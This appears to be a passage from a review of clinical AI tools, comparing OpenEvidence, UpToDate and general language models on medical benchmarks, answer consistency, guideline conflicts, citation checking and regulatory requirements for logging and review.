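| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overviews | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

The general models outperformed the clinical tools in all three comparisons. The doctors found no significant difference in safety, but they often noted clinical content missing from OpenEvidence's answers. The researchers concluded that the clinical tools are "likely safe for routine use" but not superior to general models, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

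This result does not show that models do better without retrieval, because the study did not compare systems that retrieve with systems that do not. General models can search the web too, and Google's AI Overviews also draw on web pages. The products also run on different models, and the companies do not disclose how they work, so OpenEvidence could have an excellent search and a weaker model, or the reverse. The doctors graded correctness, completeness, safety and clarity but not the citations, so the scores are little help to a doctor who uses OpenEvidence mainly to find sources.

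UpToDate also declined to answer 19% of the doctors' questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models, which may have lowered its score. If the graders gave each refusal the lowest mark, its actual answers averaged (3.17 − 0.19) / 0.81 = 3.68, about as good as Gemini's. Declining can be right when a library has no good evidence, but a doctor who needs an answer has to look elsewhere.

### The companies' objections

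Both companies disputed the study. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the study and apologise. One objection, which the journal's peer reviewers had also raised, was that the general models may have been trained on the test questions and answers. This problem, called contamination, is serious for MedQA because its questions have been public for years.

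OpenEvidence also objected to HealthBench, a test that OpenAI created and on which OpenAI's own model scored highest. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* includes OpenEvidence's example of an answer that lost 20% for not using a particular email header. Kucharski also found a published peer review that described an "unavoidable epistemic circularity" between the design of the tests and the way developers tune their models.

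The researchers added the 100 questions from doctors in response to reviewers' concerns. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, supports this account because it used only MedQA and HealthBench. It tested older models and reached much the same conclusion.

Contamination is a much weaker objection to the doctors' questions, which came from a hospital's private records. Two outside experts told Spichak that this was the most convincing part of the study, but one of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, thought that this kind of grading favours general models because they write more fluently. The chief medical officer of UpToDate's owner similarly complained that the study "confused clinical quality and complete-sounding answers", according to The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start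 beating the doctor grade knowledge bots*. UpToDate also called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. The researchers had published their grading guide and some sample questions, but not the whole set.

Finally, OpenEvidence alleged a conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the team stands by the results and had disclosed its interests as the journal requires. The dispute doesn't affect the scores, but it is a reason for someone else to repeat the test.

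TechTarget reported that one of OpenEvidence's newer models answered all 660 questions in a MedQA test correctly, while three general models scored between 99.1% and 99.7%. The general models missed only two to six questions each, so MedQA can no longer distinguish between the best systems. OpenEvidence cautioned that such tests measure a model working alone, while doctors use these tools to support their own judgement.

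### The opposite result

Later in June 2026, a second study put OpenEvidence ahead. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. They recruited 149 practising doctors, showed them pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, and asked which answer was better. The doctors did not know which system had written each answer.

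The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. A system that wins 45 of 100 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 35 has a win difference of 25 points. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also came first for usefulness, completeness, ease of checking and source quality.

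None of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions, sent out the surveys and, as Spichak notes, paid the doctors who graded the answers. About 52% of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts and may have recognised or preferred its style. OpenEvidence still led among doctors without an account, but by a smaller margin.

The rating for source quality is odd because OpenEvidence had its biggest lead there, 38.8 points, even though doctors in the main analysis saw only the text of the answers, without citations. They could judge the sources only from what the text said about them. A smaller group who saw the citations gave broadly similar results. The ratings for ease of checking were also unreliable, because two doctors who graded the same pair agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. The median comparison took about two minutes, which is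 enough to form an impression of two answers but hardly enough to open their sources.

Every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, so its poor score may partly reflect brevity rather than mistakes.

Each study used questions from people who had already chosen one kind of tool. General models did better on questions that doctors at NYU Langone had typed into a version of GPT, and OpenEvidence did better on questions from its own users. People learn what a tool is good at and ask it those questions, so each set probably favoured the kind of tool it came from.

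This cannot be the whole explanation, because the two studies also disagree about HealthBench. Oermann and colleagues had a panel of three AI models grade the answers, and OpenEvidence scored at least 14 points below every general model. When Feng and colleagues had doctors compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 14.1 points. The grading method probably accounts for much of the difference. Newer general models do not explain the reversal, since both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, although OpenEvidence may have improved between them.

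AI graders have biases. Feng and colleagues had three general models repeat the doctors' comparisons. The models' rankings generally matched the doctors' on the best system but differed on the others, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. These results are a reason for caution about the HealthBench scores in *Nature Medicine* and the AI judge in the mouth cancer study, although Vollmer and colleagues chose a judge from a company whose models they were not testing.

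Feng and colleagues have published their 620 questions, so other researchers could use them to test retrieval directly. They could run one current model with search on and off, record whether the search found the needed evidence, and have specialists grade both sets of answers. When the search found nothing useful, they could check whether the model relied on its training or made an error because of an irrelevant passage.

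## Whether the same question gets the same answer

An accuracy score averages over many questions, so it doesn't show whether two doctors who ask the same thing will get the same advice. Retrieval could make a system more consistent, because every answer starts from the same guideline text, or less consistent, because a slightly different question may bring back different passages. Few researchers have measured which effect is larger.

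### Four kinds of consistency

People who call a medical system consistent may be comparing:

- the answers to one question asked several times
- the answers to different wordings of that question
- the answers of different models that receive the same passages
- the answer and the guideline itself

A simple measure for repeated runs is the share of pairs of answers that agree. Suppose someone asks about the 82-year-old patient's apixaban ten times and gets 2.5 mg eight times and 5 mg twice. Ten answers make 45 pairs. The eight answers of 2.5 mg form 28 agreeing pairs and the two answers of 5 mg form one, so 29 of 45 pairs agree, or 64%. In general, if answer a occurs nₐ times in N runs,

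agreement = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Two doctors who each received one of those ten answers would have different doses 36% of the time.

An agreement figure needs an accuracy figure next to it, because ten answers of 5 mg would score 100% for agreement even if all ten were wrong. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested small models on 1,273 exam questions, asking each question three times. Gemma 3 4B gave the same answer more than 99% of the time but answered only 46% of the questions correctly.

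Three runs, a common choice, are also too few to show that a system answers a single question consistently. If a system gives the wrong dose one time in five, all three runs would agree 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), and a tester would see no problem.

### Where the variation comes from

Variation can start before the search, because some systems use the doctor's exact words as the query, while others have a model write it or add the earlier conversation to it. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in clinical practice*, tested the effect of earlier conversation with a European guideline on coronary disease. They asked GPT-5 mini the same question about preventing clots after bypass surgery 100 times. GPT-5 then judged whether the retrieved passages supported each answer. It marked 5 of the 100 answers as hallucinations when the question came first, and 40 when it followed ten other questions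 and answers. With up to 50 earlier exchanges, the number stayed between 37 and 44.

The search had drifted, returning passages about patients who had received stents instead of the recommendation for bypass patients. But these numbers may overstate how much the advice changed. Both answers printed in the paper recommend lifelong aspirin at the same dose, and the judge objected to the later one mainly because it added recommendation grades that were not in the retrieved text. A judge who checks answers against the retrieved passages will also reject a true statement once the search stops returning its source. The study covers only one question, so it is better evidence of how the failure happens than of how often it happens.

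The ranking is another source of variation. If the model receives only the top five passages, and the fifth and sixth have almost the same score, a trivial change in the query can swap them and change the model's input. Changing the order of the same five passages also changes the input.

Then the model writes the answer, choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely token. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model has an 80% chance of writing "2.5" and a 20% chance of writing "5", a ratio of 4 to 1. At temperature T the ratio becomes 4^(1/T). At 0.2 it is therefore 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, and the model writes "5" about once in a thousand runs. If the wrong dose had been the more likely one, the same setting would have made the error almost certain.

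At temperature 0, the model should always choose the most likely token. Jung and colleagues used that setting, but their system's answers still passed the check in some runs and failed it in others. One possible reason is that a provider's computers process many users' requests together, and tiny rounding differences between batches can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses. Every later token then depends on the one that changed.

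Finally, the system may change without the doctor knowing. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared chatbots' answers to 12 scenarios between April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini's answers changed in seven scenarios, Copilot's in five and ChatGPT's in four. Some changes brought the advice closer to the guidelines and others moved it further away. Ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the changes.

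A change to the library can matter as much as a new model, even if the average score barely changes. When Buskila gave Gemma passages from a collection of exam explanations, its accuracy rose only from 46.4% to 47.3%. But 156 answers went from wrong to right and 145 from right to wrong, so adding the library changed the outcome for 24% of the questions. Updating an existing library would probably change fewer outcomes, but a hospital that compared only average scores would miss them.

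### What fixed settings can and cannot do

A hospital can freeze the index, the model version, the instructions and the temperature. If the search compares the query with every passage, the same query then returns essentially the same list of passages. Freezing them also prevents silent updates and removes most of the randomness in the generated text. Answers can still vary because of rounding differences, or because doctors word their questions differently or ask them at different points in a conversation.

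Jung and colleagues recommend searching with only the latest question, so that earlier topics cannot affect the results. That would have helped in their test, where the question was complete. It would fail for a follow-up such as "and if the creatinine rises?", which makes no sense without the conversation. A model can rewrite the follow-up as a full question, but this introduces another source of variation, so the system should log the rewritten question.

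A frozen index also goes out of date, so the hospital has to update it. It can run the same test questions before and after each update and have a clinician review every recommendation that changed. These checks matter even more for a case base, because it grows with each patient and some models copy the decisions recorded in past cases. Only three of the 157 studies in the scoping review by Zhao and colleagues covered a system in real use or its monitoring afterwards.

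### Repeated questions with and without retrieval

Two studies repeated medical questions both with and without retrieval. Neither used clinical guidelines.

Lin and Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Source-Based Large Language Models for Preclinical Dermatology Education*, tested NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads. They gave it 121 exam questions about skin disease, three times each. In one condition it had 884 pages of medical students' notes, and in the other a blank page. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

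κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of pairs that agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| System | Measure | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM (Lin and Cho) | Fleiss' kappa | 0.679 | 0.927 |
| Gemma 3 4B (Buskila) | Agreement over three runs | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| MedGemma 4B (Buskila) | Agreement over three runs | 99.2% | 99.2% |

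If chance agreement were 20%, as with five equally common options, the NotebookLM figures would mean that 74% of pairs agreed without the notes and 94% with them. Lin and Cho suggest that this large gain arose because the search kept returning similar excerpts. But part of the gain comes from missing answers, because the kappa treats "no answer" as a separate answer. With the blank page, NotebookLM failed to choose an answer twice in the first run, 19 times in the second and 17 times in the third, so at least 17 questions went from an answer to no answer between the first two runs.

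The notes did not clearly make NotebookLM more accurate. It answered 74.4% of the questions correctly with the notes and 66.9% without them, but the score without notes rose to 77.8% when Lin and Cho excluded the questions that it had failed to answer in any run.

Buskila's models had almost no room to become more consistent because the temperature was 0.1, while Lin and Cho could not set the temperature in NotebookLM. Retrieval may make answers more consistent mainly when the sampling is not controlled, which would explain both results, but two studies with such different models and questions can't establish that.

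Other studies repeated questions without this comparison, and their results vary widely. The systematic review *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* cites one study in which 32% of ChatGPT's answers about breast cancer patients were fully consistent on repetition, and another in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent for every head and neck cancer case. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, raters scored the consistency of chatbots' answers about bone stress injuries from 1 to 3. ChatGPT averaged 2.56 and Copilot 1.89, with Perplexity, Gemini and Claude in between.

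Newer models are still not fully consistent. *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking* reports kappas between 0.72 and 0.84 over three rounds of an exam for medical laboratory staff. This is good agreement by the usual standards, but some answers changed even though the models only had to pick from a list.

Many researchers never check whether a system gives the same answer when asked the same question again. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, which tested advice about bacterial vaginosis, submitted each question once and warns that its results are a snapshot. Vollmer and colleagues asked each question about mouth cancer three times, but their article doesn't report how often the three answers agreed. The main tables in Zhao and colleagues' review count 22 studies that checked the evidence for single claims or citations and 94 that used human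 graders, but have no entry for repeatability.

### Reworded questions

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested the effect of rewording a question while keeping the evidence the same. They gave abstracts of clinical trials to eight models and asked about each treatment in positive and negative forms, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?". Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each answer by whether it described the outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain compared with the alternative treatment.

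When the researchers asked the positive question twice, the two conclusions agreed 76.2% of the time. When they asked one positive and one negative question, agreement fell to 72.0%, a statistically clear but small drop. The larger problem is that nearly a quarter of the pairs disagreed even with the same question and documents. Some of these disagreements are mild, such as "the same" against "uncertain", and the judge may have misread some answers.

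Wording mattered more in longer conversations. Yun and colleagues had a simulated patient mention a friend's good or bad experience, draw a conclusion from it, and then announce a decision. The models should have described the trials the same way each time, because the trials had not changed, but agreement was 78.4% between two positive versions and 70.7% between a positive and a negative one.

A test that compared only the text or the citations would have missed the change in the conclusions. The answers to the positive and negative questions were almost as similar in overall meaning, measured by their embeddings, as two answers to the same question, and they cited nearly the same articles.

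Using a plain term such as "womb cancer" instead of "uterine carcinosarcoma" made no clear difference to the level of agreement in this study, but the models received the same abstracts either way. In a working system, the two phrases might retrieve different documents.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) measures that extra effect using general-knowledge questions. The researchers reworded each question several times and compared the lists of passages retrieved for each version. They calculated overlap as the number of passages two lists share divided by the total number of distinct passages across the two lists. For example, two lists of five that share three passages contain seven distinct passages, so their overlap is 3/7, or 43%. Average overlap on the six question sets ranged from 27% to 52%.

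The researchers then gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the same passages for every wording. Agreement between the answers, as scored by a judge model, rose on all six sets, for example from 77.8% to 88.5% on one and from 53.2% to 68.2% on another. But using the same passages removed less than half of the disagreement on every set. Random sampling was switched off, so the rest came from the model's response to the wording. A better search would therefore solve only part of the problem, at least for a model of this size.

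The same researchers trained the model to give similar answers to different wordings of the same question, which made it more consistent without making it less accurate. Rewarding similarity alone is risky in medicine, because a model could earn the reward by repeating one wrong or vague answer. The researchers also rewarded accuracy when questions had known answers.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring this on clinical cases in *Evaluating a Guideline-Integrated Clinical Interaction Framework Vs a Standard Large Language Model*, a study of kidney-stone advice. They rewrote each of 30 invented cases as two patient questions. GPT-5.1 scored 4.51 out of 5 for following guidelines when its instructions included the guidelines' principles, and 3.63 without them. But they averaged the scores for the two wordings, so the result doesn't show whether both wordings got the same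 advice. The system also had no search function.

### Agreement between models and with the guideline

Few studies directly test whether different models give the same recommendation from the same passages. In the mouth cancer study, the five models' average scores were within 0.14 points of each other with the guideline and within 0.78 points without it. The narrower spread is encouraging, but two models can have the same average and make mistakes on different questions.

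Agreement with the guideline is closer to correctness than consistency is. A model can recognise a guideline's recommendation and still often give a doctor advice that departs from it. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) tested models in conversations. GPT-5 scored 87% for detecting the relevant guideline content, 61% for adhering to it, and 28% for identifying the guideline's title.

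The researchers also found that models followed guidelines published after the models' release, in some cases because the new edition had kept an old recommendation. A model with outdated knowledge can therefore still get a high adherence score, so a test of whether its knowledge is current has to use recommendations that changed.

### Old editions and rival societies

Consistency with "the guideline" is only clearly defined if the index holds a single edition. It may hold two, and a search by meaning has no basis for ranking the newer one higher, since both discuss the same subject in nearly the same words.

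A withdrawn recommendation is especially hard to handle. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a European Association of Urology guideline that in 2024 recommended considering the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan. The updated guideline still describes the drug's history but no longer recommends it. If both editions are in the index, a system asked about the drug could easily retrieve the old recommendation, because the new edition may contain no sentence that contradicts it. The answer would then include a genuine citation and a rationale that was sound a year earlier.

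Two current guidelines can also disagree. The American Heart Association defines high blood pressure as starting at 130/80 mmHg, while the European Society of Cardiology uses 140/90. A patient with a reading of 134/84 has hypertension under the American definition but not the European one. If the wording of the question determines which passage ranks higher, two doctors could get opposite answers, both with accurate citations.

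The third kind of conflict is between a passage and what the model learned in training. ClashEval, the 2024 study that altered drug doses on reference pages, found that the further a value was from a model's own answer, the less likely the model was to adopt it. Newer tests use real guideline revisions. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) pairs current guidelines with earlier ones and checks whether the new recommendation replaces the old one for the same clinical decision.

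The test by Zeng and colleagues, in which even the best model left out part of some revisions, also had two harder conditions. In one, the model received the old recommendation without the new evidence, and in the other it received neither. A hospital could test its own system the same way. Giving the model only the old recommendation imitates an index that nobody has updated, and shows whether the model warns the doctor or repeats the old advice as current.

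### Removing, ranking or showing the conflict

The simplest remedy for old editions is to remove them from the search. This works well in the urology example, because the search can no longer return the withdrawn recommendation. The hospital should still archive the old edition, or nobody will be able to trace last year's answers. Someone also has to decide what the new edition replaces. If it covers only part of the old one's subject, removing the whole document could remove advice that still applies. Removal also does not affect the model's memory, which may still contain the old recommendation.

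When two societies' guidelines disagree but both are current, neither should be removed. A hospital can instead rank the issuing bodies, for example by putting its national body first. Doctors then get the same default however they word the question, and the advice is more likely to fit the tests and drugs available locally. However, the ranking can hide a reasonable alternative. It also needs a rule for dates, because the preferred body's guideline may be five years older than the other's.

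The system can also show the disagreement, with the issuing body, date and recommendation grade for each side. This suits the blood pressure example, where a doctor may want to know that experts set different thresholds. The answer takes longer to read, and the method works only if the search finds both passages. It would be a poor way to handle a superseded dose, which a doctor should not have to consider. But it is useful when the model's memory contradicts the passage, because a warning lets the doctor check whether the source is wrong or the model is out of date.

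A hospital could combine these remedies by removing superseded recommendations, using its national guideline as the default, and showing any current guideline that conflicts with it. There is little evidence on how well this would work, because only 9 of the 157 studies in Zhao and colleagues' review tested how a system handles conflicting evidence.

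## How clinicians and regulators use the citations

A citation can prevent a wrong dose only if someone reads the source before the patient takes the drug. Regulators have begun to specify what a product must show so that clinicians can check its answers. It is harder to establish how often clinicians check them.

### Who asks, and about what

On October 15, 2026, the medical journal JAMA published a study of how US clinicians use OpenEvidence. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues counted about 271 million questions from 952,008 clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians, between January 2024 and June 2026. The number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. Jeannot's *OpenEvidence* (2026), a Swiss doctor's summary of the study, adds that 90% of users come back from one month to the next.

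Treatment accounted for 33.1% of physicians' questions and diagnosis for 13.9%. A wrong answer about treatment can lead directly to a wrong prescription. But most published tests of these tools cover diagnosis and exam questions, as Jeannot points out, so less is known about how well the tools answer treatment questions, which doctors ask most.

Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions were also outside the clinician's own field, with the highest share in emergency medicine. The emergency medicine figure may partly reflect how the researchers sorted the questions, since emergency doctors treat heart attacks and broken bones every day, and these could count as another specialty's subject. Still, Jena named out-of-field questions as one of the study's two main findings in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026). Physicians within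 ten years of graduating, who have had less time than older colleagues to learn to recognize a wrong answer, used OpenEvidence 2.54 times as much as their share of the workforce would predict.

Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses its articles to the company. These ties would matter more if the study had evaluated the quality of the answers. It measured only use, so it doesn't show whether the answers were right or whether patients benefited.

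In an editorial published with the study, Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross warned that a citation does not validate an answer. The model may have misread the source, or the source may not apply to the patient. Audits have found both problems in AI answers with real references.

### How doctors say they check

*Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (Super, Bawa and Asan, 2026) reports interviews with 15 primary care physicians in the Netherlands and the United States. One Dutch doctor prefers Perplexity, an AI search service, because it lists its sources, and grows suspicious when the list includes an unreliable website. Another relies on gut feeling about whether an answer looks right. A third asked a language model about a very sick 60-year-old patient; it suggested a rare disease, which the doctor confirmed in a guidebook.

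The guidebook was the strongest check because its contents did not depend on which sources the AI cited. Looking over a list of sources can reveal that the model used a bad website, but not that it misrepresented a good paper. A reader relying on intuition will catch only the errors that look odd.

A doctor who opens the sources only when an answer looks odd will miss the errors that look plausible, however good the citations are. In an invented example, if 50 answers contain a serious error and only 10 of them look odd, the doctor will miss the other 40. This habit works worst outside the doctor's own specialty, where fewer errors look odd, and many of the questions clinicians ask OpenEvidence are outside their specialty.

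Five of the 15 physicians had a significant IT role or specialist IT knowledge, so the group may have been more aware of the risks than most of their colleagues. One of them still worried that doctors would accept recommendations out of habit and miss the bad ones.

### What checking costs

One doctor told Super and colleagues that AI saves time because it presents suitable research without the doctor having to search PubMed. Reading that research to check the AI's answer would use up some of the time saved.

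OpenEvidence gave about 33 citations per answer in the audit by Lotan and colleagues. At 30 seconds per citation, a doctor would need more than 16 minutes to check one answer. In practice, a doctor would check only the statements that the decision depends on. That is feasible if the answer shows which source supports each statement, and quicker if it also quotes the relevant words.

Omissions take longer to find than false statements because the doctor has to read the material that the answer left out. A hospital in Brussels has had this problem with its own AI assistant.

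### The Brussels pilot

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that runs inside the record system of the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc. It can search the patient's documents, records from other providers in the region, the hospital's own procedures and a selection of PubMed articles. Each answer comes with an expandable list of the sources consulted. For outside documents, the physician can click a link to read the original without leaving the patient's record.

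In a one-month pilot, 18 of 28 physicians used the assistant daily. The hospital turned on the regional records and the literature search only in the last week, so the pilot mostly tested answers about the patient's notes. It offers little evidence on how physicians use citations to guidelines.

Griot and colleagues do not report how often physicians opened a source, but they do report that physicians rated an answer 47 times out of 815 (5.8%). After the hospital made the assistant available to all its physicians, nurses and students, the rate fell below 1%. Rating an answer is different from checking it, but both take extra clicks on a busy ward, so the low rate is a weak reason to doubt that most users check sources routinely.

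The comments show that some physicians did compare answers with the record. One pointed out that the assistant had misreported an eye operation, saying that two procedures were performed on the same muscle when the surgeon had performed them on different muscles. The physician still rated the answer positively, so a hospital that counted only ratings would have recorded it as a success.

Physicians labelled one answer a hallucination because the assistant had written that the team was considering palliative care, which no note mentioned. The team was considering it, but nobody had written it down yet. A check against the sources would flag the statement as ungrounded but would not show that it was correct.

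Omission was the most common reason for a negative rating. In one case, pathology results were missing because the hospital had not indexed them properly. The assistant never received the results, so its source list could not link to them, and the physician had to know that such results should exist to notice they were missing.

A complete check for omissions would take too long to be routine. The assistant passes the model up to 50,000 characters of the hospital's notes on a patient. That is roughly 8,000 words, or about half an hour of reading. Emergency physicians at the hospital spend 20 minutes per patient on average preparing a consultation, so checking the whole summary against the notes could take them longer than preparing without it.

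### Trust in right and wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from automated systems. It may lead doctors to follow incorrect advice, or to fail to act because the system did not prompt them. Citations could reduce this bias by making errors easier to find, or strengthen it by making every answer look well researched.

Good sources seem to win doctors over. The New York Times (2026) reports that Ben Long, a Mississippi doctor and self-described AI sceptic, was reassured that OpenEvidence uses only high-quality, peer-reviewed information. He began by asking it factual questions and now treats it as a "thought partner". This is one person's experience, but doctors in the comparison by Feng and colleagues also favoured OpenEvidence for source quality, although most of them saw no citations. An answer can apparently seem well sourced to readers who have not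 looked at its sources.

An experiment could test whether citations improve doctors' judgement or only raise their trust. Researchers would give doctors a mix of correct and incorrect answers, show each answer with citations to some doctors and without them to others, and record how often the doctors followed the advice. Useful citations would make doctors follow more of the correct answers and fewer of the incorrect ones. If doctors followed more of both, the citations would only be raising trust. The researchers should also log which sources the doctors opened and for how long. OpenEvidence could collect the same data from its users, which would be more informative about safety than the number of questions they ask.

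### Reconstructing an answer later

Sometimes the checking happens after the patient has come to harm. Suppose the 82-year-old patient took 5 mg of apixaban twice daily instead of 2.5 mg and had a serious bleed, and the hospital wants to know a year later what went wrong. A saved link to the dosing section of the label would not explain the mistake. The hospital would need a fuller record:

| What to keep | What it might reveal |
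|---|---|
| The question, any earlier conversation, and the search query | The doctor had asked about treating a clot in the lungs |
| The patient data that the model received | The weight of 58 kg was missing |
| The versions of the model, instructions and settings | The provider had changed the model the day before |
| The version of the index | The index still contained an old label |
| All the passages retrieved, in order | None of them included the criteria for the lower dose |
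| The passages cited | The model had cited the section on another condition |
| The final text shown to the doctor | The answer was correct and the doctor misread it |
| What the doctor did next | The doctor had rejected a correct recommendation |

The citation on the screen covers only one of the retrieved passages. The uncited passages also matter because they help show whether the search failed or the model ignored what the search found. The hospital also has to keep the text of each passage, or an archived copy of its source, because a link may later open a newer edition.

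Saving the final text is necessary because the same question may produce a different answer when asked again. An auditor can also use the saved inputs to test whether the model used a passage, by altering the passage and running the model again. This test requires access to the same model. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can keep a copy, but a commercial provider may withdraw the version that the doctor used.

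The Brussels hospital has part of such a record. It tracks which version of the model produced each response and keeps audit logs of access to patient data. But Griot and colleagues write that the application does not store data beyond the session. This protects privacy, but an investigator may have to work out what the patient's record contained when the model responded. A compromise would be to store a reference to each document and its version, and leave the document in the patient's record.

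Doctors have their own reasons to want a lasting record. One US physician told Super and colleagues that references in a chatbot's answer are hard to return to, unlike those in a textbook. The physician also imagined telling a patient's lawyer that ChatGPT had recommended the treatment, and thought that pointing to a textbook would win more sympathy.

A complete log could also work against the doctor by showing that nobody opened the source before a harmful prescription. If hospitals judged doctors by these logs, some doctors would probably click on links without reading them, which would make the logs look better without making patients safer.

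### The US test of independent review

US law exempts decision-support software from the rules for medical devices if it meets four criteria. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026) explains the criteria. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the criteria in other ways.

Under three of the criteria, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, must work with medical information such as patient records and guidelines, and must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it. Software that offers a single recommendation, such as one dose, can fall outside this exemption. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

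The remaining criterion is the one that matters for citations. Developers must intend the software to let professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. The FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the intended users and patients
- the patient data that the software needs, and how to obtain them
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of any validation studies
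- facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values

The sources should also be available to the user, with a date or version for each guideline.

In one FDA example, software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease meets the criterion because it names the guidelines, shows how the patient's data match their criteria, and reports any expected data missing from the record. In another, software ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It shows the doctor which patient data it used, but it fails the criterion because it does not supply the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

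A list of citations would not be enough. For the apixaban question, a better display would name the April 2025 label and show that the patient meets its criteria for age (82) and weight (58 kg) but not creatinine (1.0 mg/dL), and that two of the three are enough for the 2.5 mg dose. A doctor could check this in seconds and would notice if the weight were wrong. If the record had no weight, the display should flag the gap. The FDA also advises developers to put the most important information first and avoid overloading the user, which is hard to reconcile with 33 equally prominent links.

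The test may be harder to meet for systems that cite past patients. If a doctor needs full reports to review a recommendation based on clinical studies, they probably also need the full patient record to review one based on a past case. Privacy rules may prevent them from seeing it. A reference labelled only "Similar case", like the one in DeepRare's sample answer, gives the doctor very little to review.

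The criterion does not require citation faithfulness, since a doctor could check the dose against the label just as well if the model had taken it from memory. The FDA's recommendations for this criterion also do not include a log of individual answers, so a product could follow them and still leave the hospital unable to investigate last year's dose.

The test also requires that doctors be able to review the basis of an answer, but not evidence that they do. The FDA partly allows for this by excluding software intended for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, because doctors would have too little time to review its advice. It adds that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis in practice. Such a test would be more convincing if it included some wrong answers and counted how many the doctors caught.

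### Logging and oversight in the EU

Most of the requirements in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before they go on the market. The requirements generally would not apply to a reference tool that does not count as a medical device.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must keep any logs they control for at least six months. A hospital would be wise to keep them longer, because a patient may complain years later.

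A citation list would not satisfy the logging duty, because it is part of the answer and may leave no record of how the system worked. But the Act does not explicitly require a medical system's log to contain every retrieved passage. It is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, whose logs must include the time of use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A similar list for medical retrieval would give investigators much of what they need.

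Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires that users be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately, and that the system's instructions describe its capabilities and limits. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, stay alert to automation bias, and override or disregard its output. Citations help with both duties, but they do not show how often the search misses a relevant guideline, and staff on a busy ward may not have time to check them.

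An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, and from December 2, 2027 for other high-risk systems.

Before these dates, the Brussels hospital notified the Belgian regulator of its assistant as a medical device for the hospital's own use. Griot and colleagues report that they prepared for the Act with technical documentation, version control, user training and monitoring. Doctors don't see most of this work, and a source list could not replace it.

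### The UK's test of a guideline tool

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has tested a guideline-retrieval tool in its AI Airlock, a programme in which the regulator and developers study medical AI products together before settling how the rules should apply. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* (2025) covers a pilot that ended in March 2025. According to the accompanying web page, MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the report is not formal guidance.

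The tool, SmartGuideline, comes from a company called AutoMedica. It answers doctors' questions from NICE guidance and some of the drug information in the British National Formulary, and gives references to the originals. Doctors received questions drawn from these sources and answered them with either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o, without knowing which. People then checked every response:

| Version of SmartGuideline | Measure | SmartGuideline | ChatGPT-4o |
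|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | Hallucinations | 0 of 413 | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
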